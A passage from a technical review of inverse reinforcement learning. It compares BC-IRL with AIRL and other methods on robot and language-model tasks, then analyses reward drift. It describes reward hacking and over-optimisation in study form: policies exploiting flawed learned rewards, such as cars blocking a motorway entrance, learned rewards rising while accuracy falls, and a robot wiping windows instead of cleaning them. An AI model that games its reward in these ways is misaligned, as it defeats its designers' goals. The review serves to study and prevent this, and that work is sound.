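The method gets its best results on the arm. The original targets lie in a cube with 20-centimetre sides. New policies trained on BC-IRL's frozen reward succeeded in 100% of attempts at such targets, and those trained on AIRL's succeeded in 96%. Szot and colleagues then enlarged the cube's sides to 25, 40 and 55 centimetres. The table compares new policies trained on the frozen rewards with old policies without further training.

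| Side of the cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% ± 16 | 34% ± 1 | 48% ± 6 | 35% ± 1 |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original, so fewer than 5% of its targets lie where the expert demonstrated. A stricter version excluded the original region and gave almost the same result in the hardest case, 78% for BC-IRL against 34% for AIRL.

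The comparison with cloning needs some care, because the new policies practised for a million time steps on the new targets and the cloned policy didn't practise at all. The result shows that a learned reward makes useful practice possible where no other reward is available. It doesn't show that BC-IRL gets more out of the recordings with the same amount of experience. AIRL is the fairer comparison, since its new policies had the same practice. On the largest cube they did slightly worse than AIRL's old policy, which succeeded 38% of the time without any. (AIRL's result in this setting is 34% in the main comparison and 38% in two tables of the appendix, which makes little difference.)

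Continuing to train the old policy on the frozen reward gave similar results to training a new one, with 80% for BC-IRL and 38% for AIRL on the largest cube. But when Szot and colleagues left out the original region, AIRL's old policy fell to 5% on the smallest of the enlarged cubes after further training. The same reward had trained new policies to nearly 100% there, so the reward alone can't explain the failure.

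These runs used no entropy bonus, so BC-IRL could have learned a flat reward, as in the two-action example. The retraining results show it didn't, probably because this expert varied much less and the reward could peak at the target.

Fewer recordings made surprisingly little difference. On the 40-centimetre cube, BC-IRL's reward trained policies to 100% with five recorded reaches, the same as with 100, while AIRL's result fell from 93% to 84%. On the largest cube the numbers are erratic:

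| Recorded reaches | BC-IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% ± 16 | 38% ± 6 |
| 50 | 70% ± 17 | 40% ± 5 |
| 25 | 56% ± 12 | 48% ± 9 |
| 5 | 69% ± 19 | 42% ± 2 |

Results should not be worse with 25 recordings than with five, so the dip is probably noise. It also shows roughly how uncertain the headline figure is. BC-IRL has about twice AIRL's success rate with 100 recordings, but its lead at 25 is within the spread between runs.

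### Sensitivity to the learning rates

BC-IRL has two learning rates, one for the policy and one for the reward. Szot and colleagues tried 16 combinations on the arm's original targets, running each combination three times.

| Policy learning rate | Reward rate 0.0001 | Reward rate 0.001 | Reward rate 0.01 | Reward rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 96% | 96% | 89% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
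| 0.01 | 14% | 28% | 11% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 33% | 2% | 32% |

In the upper left, changing either the policy rate or the reward rate tenfold made little difference. With a policy rate of 0.01 or more, training often failed completely. The 28% average success rate has a spread of 48 points across three runs, which means that one run succeeded in roughly 83% of attempts and the other two in almost none. A high reward rate was less harmful than a high policy rate.

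Ordinary PPO can also fail when its steps are too large. The experiment includes no runs of PPO on a fixed reward at the same learning rates, so it isn't clear how much of the fragility comes from learning the reward. A designer with no other reward would also have trouble noticing the failures, because the success rates in the table come from checking whether the arm reached the target, and the designer may not have that information.

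### Three fingers and one demonstration

The TriFinger is a robot hand with three fingers, each with three joints. Every fingertip has to reach its own target within five time steps without another finger blocking it. BC-IRL and AIRL each learned a reward from a single demonstration, and Szot and colleagues repeated the experiment five times.

With the demonstrated start and target, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at a squared distance of 0.002 from the target, and those trained on AIRL's at 0.007. When the starting joint positions varied around the demonstrated ones, the squared distances rose to 0.0061–0.0065 for BC-IRL and about 0.012 for AIRL. If these are squared metres for a single fingertip, the typical error in the varied settings was about 8 centimetres for BC-IRL and 11 for AIRL, which is not very precise for a hand.

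BC-IRL's error was about the same whether the starting positions varied a little or five times as much. An error caused by leaving the demonstrated region would normally grow with distance from that region. A simpler explanation for the error is that the new policies trained for only 100,000 steps, a fifth of the number used for reward learning.

These tasks are all short, with five to 50 steps, and the aim in each is to get something to a given position. The distance to the target therefore describes almost everything that the reward has to capture. None of the experiments uses a task like window cleaning, Szot and colleagues' motivating example, in which the reward would have to balance several aims.

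### Learning a cost from a video

The earlier method from Das and colleagues did run on a real robot. It learns a cost from video by differentiating through a planner. A trained network first reduces each camera image to four *keypoints*, points that tend to follow the object in the robot's grip. The cost is a weighted sum of squared distances between the keypoints and their positions in a goal image. The goal image comes from the demonstration, so the method has to learn only the weights.

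In the first experiment, a Kuka arm moved an object sideways. Das and colleagues learned costs from one or ten automatically generated demonstrations and tested them on five others. The learned costs brought the predicted keypoints closer to the goal than either an unweighted cost or a cost from Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. They also sensibly gave small weights to vertical distances, because the object never moved vertically, and to a keypoint that was stuck on the background.

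The apprenticeship cost had a similar pattern of weights, but all of them were much smaller, so the planner moved too little in its single gradient step. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a larger step would have improved this baseline. Their own method didn't need a larger step because it had learned weights that suited the planner's step size. Part of its measured advantage therefore comes from matching one optimiser's settings, and would disappear with a planner that runs until it converges.

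In the second experiment, the robot had to place a bottle on a shelf, given a single video of a person doing it. The movement goes sideways and then down. The table gives the mean squared distance between the keypoints and the goal after the robot carried out its plan from each of two starting positions.

| Cost | Start near the person's | Start closer to the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, same weights throughout | 41.0 | 3.6 |
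| Learned, separate weights for each time step | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Learned, weights that change smoothly over time | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Unweighted | 27.0 | 15.8 |

After training, the cost functions with changing weights emphasised horizontal distance in the first half and vertical distance in the second. The cost function with constant weights can't represent that order, and from the harder starting position it did worse than no learning. A gradient through the planner can therefore tune a cost function of the right form, but it can't make up for one that leaves out something essential.

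The bottle task also relied on more than one video. The dynamics model was trained partly on data from controllers that could already roughly place the bottle. Das and colleagues name learning a good visual model as one of their main challenges.

Szot and colleagues couldn't compare BC-IRL with this method directly because BC-IRL has no dynamics model, so they built a version of BC-IRL that replaces PPO with a similar planner and gave it the true dynamics of the point task. Without the obstacle, new policies trained on its reward reached 0.06 from the original starting positions and 0.07 from new ones, close to the results with PPO. This suggests that, at least on this task, a reward can transfer without being learned through PPO's random exploration. With the obstacle, this version failed to reduce the imitation loss even with the true dynamics. Szot and colleagues suspect that over 50 steps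 the planner gets stuck in local optima and becomes hard to differentiate through.

### A reward for fitting data

The same two-level structure can apply to a model that predicts or generates data. The model is the policy, its output is the action, and the recorded data are the expert's demonstrations. Such models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which is the equivalent of behavioral cloning. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model can do better by training on a reward, with maximum likelihood used only to choose the reward.

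The inner level trains the model to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. The reward compares the model's output $\hat y$ with the recorded answer $y$,

$$r_U(\hat y, y) = -(\hat y - y)^\top U\,(\hat y - y),$$

where $U$ is a matrix that sets how much an error in each direction costs. The outer level picks the $U$ whose trained model gives the recorded answers the highest likelihood.

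If the data and the model are both Gaussian, the problem has an exact solution, and with a single output it takes only a few lines. Let the recorded answers have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the model output a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The reward is $-u(\hat y-y)^2$, so the inner objective is

$$-u\left[(m-\mu)^2 + s^2 + \sigma^2\right] + \frac{\tau}{2}\log s^2 + \text{constant}.$$

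The best mean is $m = \mu$ for any positive $u$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives $s^2 = \tau/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when the model's variance equals the data's, so the outer level chooses

$$u = \frac{\tau}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In general, $U = \frac{\tau}{2}\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise in the data, so the penalty should be smaller when the data are noisier. For example, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\tau = 1$, the right weight is 0.125. A weight of 1 would give the model a variance of 0.5, one eighth of the noise variance in the data.

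As in the two-action example, the entropy bonus makes the settled reward reflect how variable the expert is. Without it, the model's variance would shrink to zero for every value of $u$.

When no exact solution is available, Benechehab and colleagues use the full hypergradient, $-H^{-1}M$ times the gradient of the outer loss. To avoid inverting $H$, they use the *conjugate gradient* method, which solves $Hv = \nabla_\theta L$ for $v$ by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by $H$. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without building the matrix. The reward's gradient is then $-M^\top v$. They prefer this to differentiating through the updates, as BC-IRL does, because storing a long series of updates takes too much memory. However, the formula assumes the inner training has converged.

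In a test on artificial data, the reward had one parameter, $u$, which started at 1. Over 100 outer updates, each with 50 inner updates, $u$ moved close to the theoretical value. This is a useful check that the gradient works with a neural network and noisy training, though a single parameter is the easiest case.

A harder test used recorded data from HalfCheetah, where the model predicts the simulated body's next state. The results in the table are averages over three datasets, and lower is better in both columns.

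| Training method | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.74 | 0.56 |
| Reward with $U$ fixed to the identity | 2.05 | 5.81 |
| Reward with $U$ from the data's covariance | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Reward with $U$ from the hypergradient | 1.99 | 2.16 |

Training directly on the likelihood, which is the outer objective, gave a far better likelihood than training on any of the rewards. The reward-trained models had less than half the squared error of the likelihood-trained model, which matters for planners that use only the predicted mean. But the fixed reward achieved nearly the same squared error as the learned one, although it was not learned. Using the hypergradient to learn the reward recovered much of the likelihood lost with the fixed reward. Benechehab and colleagues left open whether these models lead to better control.

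The paper also reports classification results in which training with a reward did better than maximum likelihood: 82.0% against 79.8% accuracy at predicting credit defaults, and 52.4% against 48.6% at classifying poker hands. In these runs, $U$ came from a formula based on the covariance of the training answers, so the results aren't evidence about the gradient. The formula is approximate because it uses the total variation in the answers, including the part explained by the inputs.

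Unlike the arm's reward, this learned reward needs the recorded answer $y$ as an input, so it can't score an output for a question that nobody has answered. A designer could use it to train another model on the same data, but couldn't extend the training to new targets, which BC-IRL's reward makes possible for the arm. Benechehab and colleagues describe the reward's form as restrictive and leave the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

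### Alternating updates for reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do train language models on a learned reward. They consider the two-level problem too expensive for models of this kind, and alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy instead. Their objective is

$$\max_\psi \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[R_\psi\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[R_\psi\right],$$

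where $R_\psi$ scores a worked solution to a problem. The reward learns to separate the expert's solutions from the model's, and the model learns to earn more reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's mathematics, presents learning from demonstrations in the same form.

Alternating between reward and policy updates drops the hypergradient's term for the policy's response to the reward. With this objective, that term is zero if the policy is optimal. The policy and the reward are trained in opposite directions on the same objective, apart from an expert term that the policy can't affect, so a small change in an optimal policy's parameters has no first-order effect on the objective. BC-IRL can't drop the term, because an imitation loss generally has a nonzero gradient at the policy that is optimal under the learned reward.

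The expense is also a stronger objection to the full hypergradient than to the one-step version. The one-step formula needs only the bracket for each solution $y$ that the model sampled for a problem $x$, and a program can estimate it without second derivatives. After the policy step, it computes the gradient $v$ of the log-probability of the expert's solutions, as in ordinary supervised training. It then goes back to the old parameters, moves them slightly along $v$, and measures the change in the sampled solution's log-probability:

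$$\frac{\log \pi_{\theta+\epsilon v}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\epsilon}.$$

The reward model takes one training step with these numbers as weights on the advantages. Each round needs roughly one more supervised step and one more scoring pass than usual. With Adam, $v$ also has to pass through the optimiser's derivative, and in low-precision arithmetic the small difference could be lost to rounding errors. The gradient takes little compute, but it could still be too noisy to use.

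R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, trains a classifier to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The good examples are expert solutions and the model's own solutions whose final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the model's solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that a program or another language model has deliberately corrupted. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's probability that the solution is good. Each round takes three training steps on the classifier and one on the policy.

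The policy update is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples eight solutions to a problem and uses each one's reward, relative to the group's mean and spread, as its advantage. GRPO has no learned critic, so differentiating through it would avoid the earlier problems with a fixed or outdated critic.

The table compares R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning (the language-model version of cloning) and reinforcement learning that uses a program to check the final answer. Each figure is an average over three models with four to eight billion parameters. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and the other two benchmarks contain exam questions, one in many subjects and the other in medicine. The R-AIRL column is for the version that scores only the end of each solution.

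| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.1% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.7% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| MedReason | 70.8% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

R-AIRL did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Outside GSM8K, the differences are small and average out to about zero. The answer checker was better in all nine. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, supervised fine-tuning and every version solved less than 5% of the problems.

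Much of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from the rule about matching answers. When the expert's answer is correct, comparing final answers acts as a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of external verifiers. In a test on a smaller model, R-AIRL reached 31% on GSM8K when the classifier only separated expert solutions from the model's. Adding the rule raised accuracy to 56%, and the corruptions then made little difference. The arm's designer has no comparable label to add, because the recordings contain only states and actions.

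More detailed rewards made training less stable. When R-AIRL trained the classifier on every token, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out questions did not. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the policy's reward.

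The reward from that failed run could still rank solutions well. When the weakened model produced 16 solutions to each problem and the learned reward was used to pick one, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%. This method helped in 26 of 27 settings, and rewards learned on one benchmark also helped on the others. So a reward can rank a fixed set of solutions well and still be a poor target for training, where the policy keeps moving towards whatever the reward overrates. The transfer tests only ranked solutions, so they don't show whether the rewards would work for retraining.

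### Larger models and the missing experiment

Other recent methods for language models also avoid differentiating through the policy's training, for different reasons. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) starts from the same outer objective as BC-IRL with a log-probability loss, which is to find a reward that leads to a policy under which the expert's answers are likely. It adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the optimal policy has a known form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\psi(x,y)/\tau)$. The gradient for the reward is then the average reward gradient on the expert's answers minus the average reward gradient on the policy's answers, as in the maximum-entropy method.

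In Cai and colleagues' final algorithm, a single language model both writes answers and judges them. As judge, it is given an expert answer and one of its own, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. An earlier version judged one answer at a time and became unstable, because a judge can only guess once the policy writes as well as the expert. Cai and colleagues report gains over the best methods that also lack a checker: 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 8.2 points on harder mathematics with seven billion, and 19.1 points in win rate against expert poems. These are good results for learning from demonstrations, but the judge needs an expert's answer to the same question, so it can't be used as a reward on new questions.

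*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward for each token. This reward is close to $\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$ from the last section, which only reflects how often the expert takes each action. The paper measures the token reward relative to a baseline and then uses it for reinforcement learning.

Two methods keep an explicit outer level. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), one model proposes reward functions, several policies train on them, and the proposer learns from the policies' scores on validation problems. Validation and test scores rose steadily on household tasks in a text-based simulator and on two mathematics benchmarks. The paper says the proposer successfully approximates the meta-gradient. The rising scores show that the search works, but to show that its steps resemble the meta-gradient, the paper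 would have to compute that gradient and compare them.

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to write comments that help another correct its answers. With two models of one billion parameters each, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 46.6%, compared with 39.6% when the commenting model was fixed and 36.6% without comments. The experiments extend to models with eight billion parameters, so two-level training is feasible at that size. This case is easier than BC-IRL's because both models maximise the probability of a correct final answer. At the answering model's optimum, its response to a change in the comments has no first-order effect on that probability, so the difficult part of the hypergradient is again zero. Unlike in BC-IRL, the outer signal comes from an answer checker rather than demonstrations.

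None of these methods learns a language model's reward by differentiating an imitation loss through its policy update. MetaOPD comes closest because it differentiates such a loss through a trial update, but it learns weights for the tokens of a teacher's signal rather than a reward. The two-policy method of Zeng and colleagues learns a reward, but their tests used four-layer transformers, which are tiny by current standards. The largest networks published for BC-IRL's own procedure are those for the arm and the fingers, which have one hidden layer of 128 units.

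## How the learned reward departs from the designer's goal

*Reward drift* is a departure of the learned reward from the designer's goal, so that optimising the reward harder or elsewhere gives unwanted behaviour. The co-trained policy can look perfect all the while. There are three main ways for a reward to drift, and each could happen to the robot arm:

- In *compensation*, the reward makes up for a weakness of one learner and misleads another. Suppose the co-trained policy always overshoots by 3 centimetres. The imitation loss is then lowest when the reward peaks 3 centimetres short of the target. A new learner that stops exactly at the peak will miss the target by 3 centimetres.
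- With *poor coverage*, the reward is wrong in states that the co-trained policy never visited. Suppose that policy never folded the arm back against its base, and the reward network happens to output 1.3 there, compared with 1.0 at the target. A new policy that starts with random movements may find the folded position and stay in it.
- In *over-optimisation*, someone optimises the reward for longer than it was trained to withstand. Suppose the reward is highest at the target but also rises slightly as the elbow straightens. At first, nearly all the gain comes from learning to reach. Once the reaches are reliable, the only way to earn more is to straighten the elbow, and further training pushes the joint against its stop.

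The three can occur together. A long training run, for instance, is also more likely to find an unvisited state with a high reward.

### Rewards that suit one learner

A learned reward can cancel a fault in the policy update, as well as the critic errors discussed earlier. Most policy-gradient programs omit the weight $\gamma^t$ on step $t$, which biases the update if the real goal is the discounted return. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that some combination of a learned reward and a learned discount factor makes the biased update equal to the correct one.

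One such combination is easy to check. Set the learner's discount factor to 0, so that it counts only the immediate reward, include the time step in the state, and let the learned reward be

$$r_\psi(s_t,a_t) = \gamma^t Q^\pi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the action value under the designer's own reward. The update then weights each action by $\gamma^t Q^\pi$, which is exactly what the correct gradient does.

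This reward is correct for a learner that ignores the future, but only while that learner's policy is $\pi$. A learner that looks ahead would count the future many times and could get stuck in a loop, as Dabney and Barto's agent did when they used the value function as its reward.

Language models provide some evidence that the best reward depends on the learner. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models were trained by policy gradient on each of several publicly available reward models, rescaled to the same range, with three runs per combination. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting policy. The paper also notes that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher if its scores vary little over the policy's responses. The experiment shows that a reward model's success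 with one learner is weak evidence that it will succeed with another, but it doesn't demonstrate compensation, because the reward models had not adapted to any particular learner.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, by contrast, the learned rewards trained agents that used a different algorithm. They also kept working when the environment's dynamics changed, whereas methods that transferred a policy did not generalise well. Each reward had to work for many randomly initialised agents, so compensating for one agent's quirks would not have helped. A weakness that all the agents shared could still have affected the reward.

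### Retraining on frozen rewards

The most direct evidence of drift comes from rewards learned from preferences. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward together, fitting the reward to comparisons between short clips of the policy's behaviour. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some randomness. They then trained new policies on the learned reward and scored them by the true reward.

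On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the co-trained policy was trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps in total. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer co-training improved the co-trained policies but made the new policies perform worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that longer practice made retraining worse because a skilled policy produces mostly good clips. After 8 million steps of practice, the comparisons were concentrated among clips with high true reward, whereas with 1 million steps they covered the whole range. On this explanation, the rewards from the longer runs were learned from little data on how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy needs because it starts out behaving badly. In a ten-by-ten grid, however,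 longer practice did not make retraining noticeably worse.

A second experiment shows more clearly how poor coverage causes failure. A 20-by-20 grid contained two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The co-trained policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons included little of the outside room, and the reward networks sometimes gave it very high values. Some new policies did much better than the co-trained ones, but almost as many earned almost no reward. McKinney and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly (with a small entropy bonus), so insufficient training can't explain the failures.

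They then averaged the rewards of five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the data. With the average, every new policy did at least as well as the co-trained one, while the co-trained policies hardly changed. A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the reward in each of 200 unvisited squares is wrong by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will typically be about 2.7. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2, which may be too small to attract the agent. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five networks share.

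Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, got better results by starting from a designer-written reward. Their method, PBRR, adds a learned correction to this reward. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and adjusts the correction to fit preferences between the two. It penalises corrections where the designer's reward already ranked the pair correctly. Otherwise, it is biased towards lowering the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising it for the better.

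The tasks came from a benchmark in which the designer's reward leads to bad behaviour. In the traffic task, rewarding the average speed of all vehicles leads self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance, because cars that can't join don't slow the others down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them with different random seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring.

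Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than the policies had trained during repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, performance stayed the same or improved. In the glucose task, where the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, the same frozen reward that had trained good policies led to worse ones after substantially more steps, which is over-optimisation. The researchers suggest training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. This part of the study used only three seeds.

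The designer's reward probably explains much of PBRR's success. In a small grid task, PBRR no longer reached near-optimal performance when a randomly initialised network replaced that reward.

In the same grid, an agent should water every tomato, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each. A standard method learned its reward from scratch, using many comparisons in which visiting more tomato squares was better. After 1,800 preferences, its learned reward counted every step onto a tomato square, and the resulting policy stayed on a single tomato. Presumably few of the compared trajectories had done this, so the learned reward fitted the data well.

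### What carries over to BC-IRL

Both studies fitted rewards to preferences rather than using one-step meta-gradients, so their results don't measure how often a BC-IRL reward would fail. The argument about coverage still applies, because it depends only on which states contribute to the reward's training. It may apply more strongly to BC-IRL, which uses each batch of experience for one reward update and then discards it, whereas the method that McKinney and colleagues studied keeps all the comparisons it collects, including those from early in training. Once the co-trained policy reaches the target reliably, the reward gets little further training in the states that an untrained policy would visit. Later updates can still change its values there, because the reward network uses the same weights for every state.

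Szot and colleagues' results are mixed. New policies learned well from the frozen reward on the arm, but on the obstacle task only the policies trained alongside the reward were reliable, which fits the pattern McKinney and colleagues found. A direct test would be to save BC-IRL's reward at several points during training and train new policies on each version. If new policies did worse with the last reward than with an earlier one, the cause could be a loss of coverage.

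The finding about longer training is also a reason for caution about the results on the arm and the obstacle task. New policies there never trained for longer than the reward learning took, so the results don't show what happens to a policy that trains on a BC-IRL reward for much longer.

### When a small error guarantees a good policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that measuring a learned reward's accuracy can rule out drift only if the error is very small. Lukas Fluri's summary on the forum LessWrong gives the exact statements.

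Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one, and $D$ the distribution of state-action pairs in the data used to train it. The error is the average difference between the two rewards, as a share of the true reward's range:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right] \le \epsilon.$$

The *regret* of a policy is its shortfall from the best possible return $J_R$, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1:

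$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J_R - J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R - \min J_R}.$$

The positive result is that if $D$ gives every state-action pair some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. Any policy that is optimal under $\hat R$ has regret below $L$ if

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

The bound depends on the rarest pair in the data. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common pairs and the designer will accept a regret of 0.1. The first two factors multiply to at most $1/\sqrt 2$, so the average error must be below about 7 millionths of the reward's range. Uneven data make the requirement stricter. It can't be relaxed much, because Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the best possible.

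The negative result applies to an error bound $\epsilon$ chosen in advance. Suppose some policy $\pi$ has regret of at least $L$, and the state-action pairs it ever visits have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data. Then $\pi$ is optimal under some learned reward with error at most $\epsilon$. One such reward equals the true reward except on the pairs that $\pi$ visits, where it equals the true reward's maximum. The error on each altered pair is at most the true reward's full range, so the average error is below $\epsilon$. The policy $\pi$ is optimal under this learned reward because it earns the maximum possible reward on every step.

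The bad policy might fold the arm against its base and keep it there. If the pairs on the way to that position make up 0.5% of the data, a reward with an average error of 0.5% can make folding optimal. More data of the same kind would not help. If at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies visit entirely separate sets of pairs, no distribution of data is safe, because the data can't cover all of them well. Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

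These worst-case results prove that a misleading reward with a small error exists, but not that training would find it. Fluri acknowledges this in the summary and leaves open how much of the failure seen in practice comes from such rewards. The two-room grid suggests that the worry is realistic, because ordinary networks gave high rewards to squares missing from the data without being designed to.

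### Why a low imitation loss is weaker evidence

BC-IRL's outer loss compares actions, not rewards, so it doesn't measure the error in the theorem. A policy can choose the right actions for reasons unrelated to the current reward. In the two-action example, the co-trained policy's imitation loss is at its minimum even though the learned rewards settle at equal values. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and both learned rewards settle at 0.5. The reward error is then half the range on both actions, and a new policy that starts by choosing each action half the time has a regret of 0.5.

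The theorem's guarantee also requires data on every pair, but the imitation loss uses only pairs from the recordings. Even if the loss measured the reward's error perfectly on those pairs, the smallest probability in the bound would be zero, so matching the expert exactly would guarantee nothing about the folded arm.

A designer also can't fix this by estimating $\epsilon$ directly, because that would require the true reward, or at least reliable judgements based on it. Moreover, many rewards that differ greatly from the true one are harmless. For example, adding potential-based shaping can make $\epsilon$ large without changing the best policy.

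### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect geometrically for Markov decision processes.

A policy's *occupancy measure* $\eta$ gives the discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. The policy's expected return, $J_R(\pi) = \eta\cdot R$, is the sum over pairs of that time multiplied by the reward, so it is linear in $\eta$. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex shape with flat sides, and optimising a reward means moving across this shape in the reward's direction.

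If training follows the steepest path for the learned reward, it moves straight in that reward's direction while it is inside the shape. The true return also rises if the angle between the learned and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side. The new direction still raises the learned return but may lower the true one. Each further turn slows the rise in the learned return and is another point where the true return could start to fall.

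As a simple example, a robot has three hours to clean windows. It cleans $x$ windows thoroughly, at two hours each, and wipes $y$ windows quickly, at one hour each, where $x$ and $y$ can be fractions. The designer values only $x$, but the learned reward is $x + y$. The robot starts out doing nothing.

| Stage | $x$ | $y$ | Learned reward | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
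| Time runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End of training | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

At first, the steepest path raises $x$ and $y$ equally. Once the robot has filled the three hours, it can increase the learned reward only by replacing each thorough clean with two quick wipes. As it does this, the designer's reward falls back to zero.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small grids, trees and random decision problems to find out how often optimising a learned reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. They varied the distance between the learned and true rewards, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of cases. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks.

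They also derived a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards. Training should stop before the first step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert\hat R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\hat R\rVert$ is the length of the learned reward, counting only directions in which $\eta$ can move. The left side is the learned return gained per unit of distance. Divided by $\lVert\hat R\rVert$, it is the cosine of the angle between the step and the learned reward. If this angle plus $\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, some reward within the limit would fall, and the rule stops training.

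In the window example, the angle between the two rewards is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. The second would gain only 0.45, so training stops at one thorough clean and one wipe. This is the best point on the path for the designer, although spending all the time on thorough cleaning would give 1.5. If the designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37 and training would have continued to the bad end of the path.

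With a correct limit, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule guards against every reward function within the limit. If the learned reward in the window example had been exactly right, stopping early would have lost a third of the achievable return.

### Testing on new policies

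A retraining test can reveal drift before anyone relies on the reward, though it doesn't prevent it. To detect whether the reward compensates for a weakness in the original learner, the test should train the new policy with a different algorithm or network. Otherwise the new policy may have the same weakness, and the reward will seem fine. To detect over-optimisation, the test has to run for at least as long as the eventual training.

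A few runs can also miss a flaw in the reward. If a third of new policies trained on a reward fail, the chance that every run succeeds is about 30% with three runs but less than 2% with ten. Szot and colleagues used three runs for most of their tests. A designer also needs a way to judge the new policies without the learned reward, such as watching whether the arm reaches the target. A test in familiar surroundings can still miss an error that matters only elsewhere, as with Michaud and colleagues' disappearing goal blocks.

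### Training the reward with varied learners and starts

Varying the learners during reward learning addresses the cause of the mismatch between the learned reward and the designer's goal. If the reward must train several policies with different networks and critics, correcting one learner's overshoot makes the others fall short, so the outer gradients partly cancel. Restarting some policies from scratch also improves coverage, because each restart adds experience from the states an untrained policy visits. The lifetime method partly does both, but each new agent has to learn the task again.

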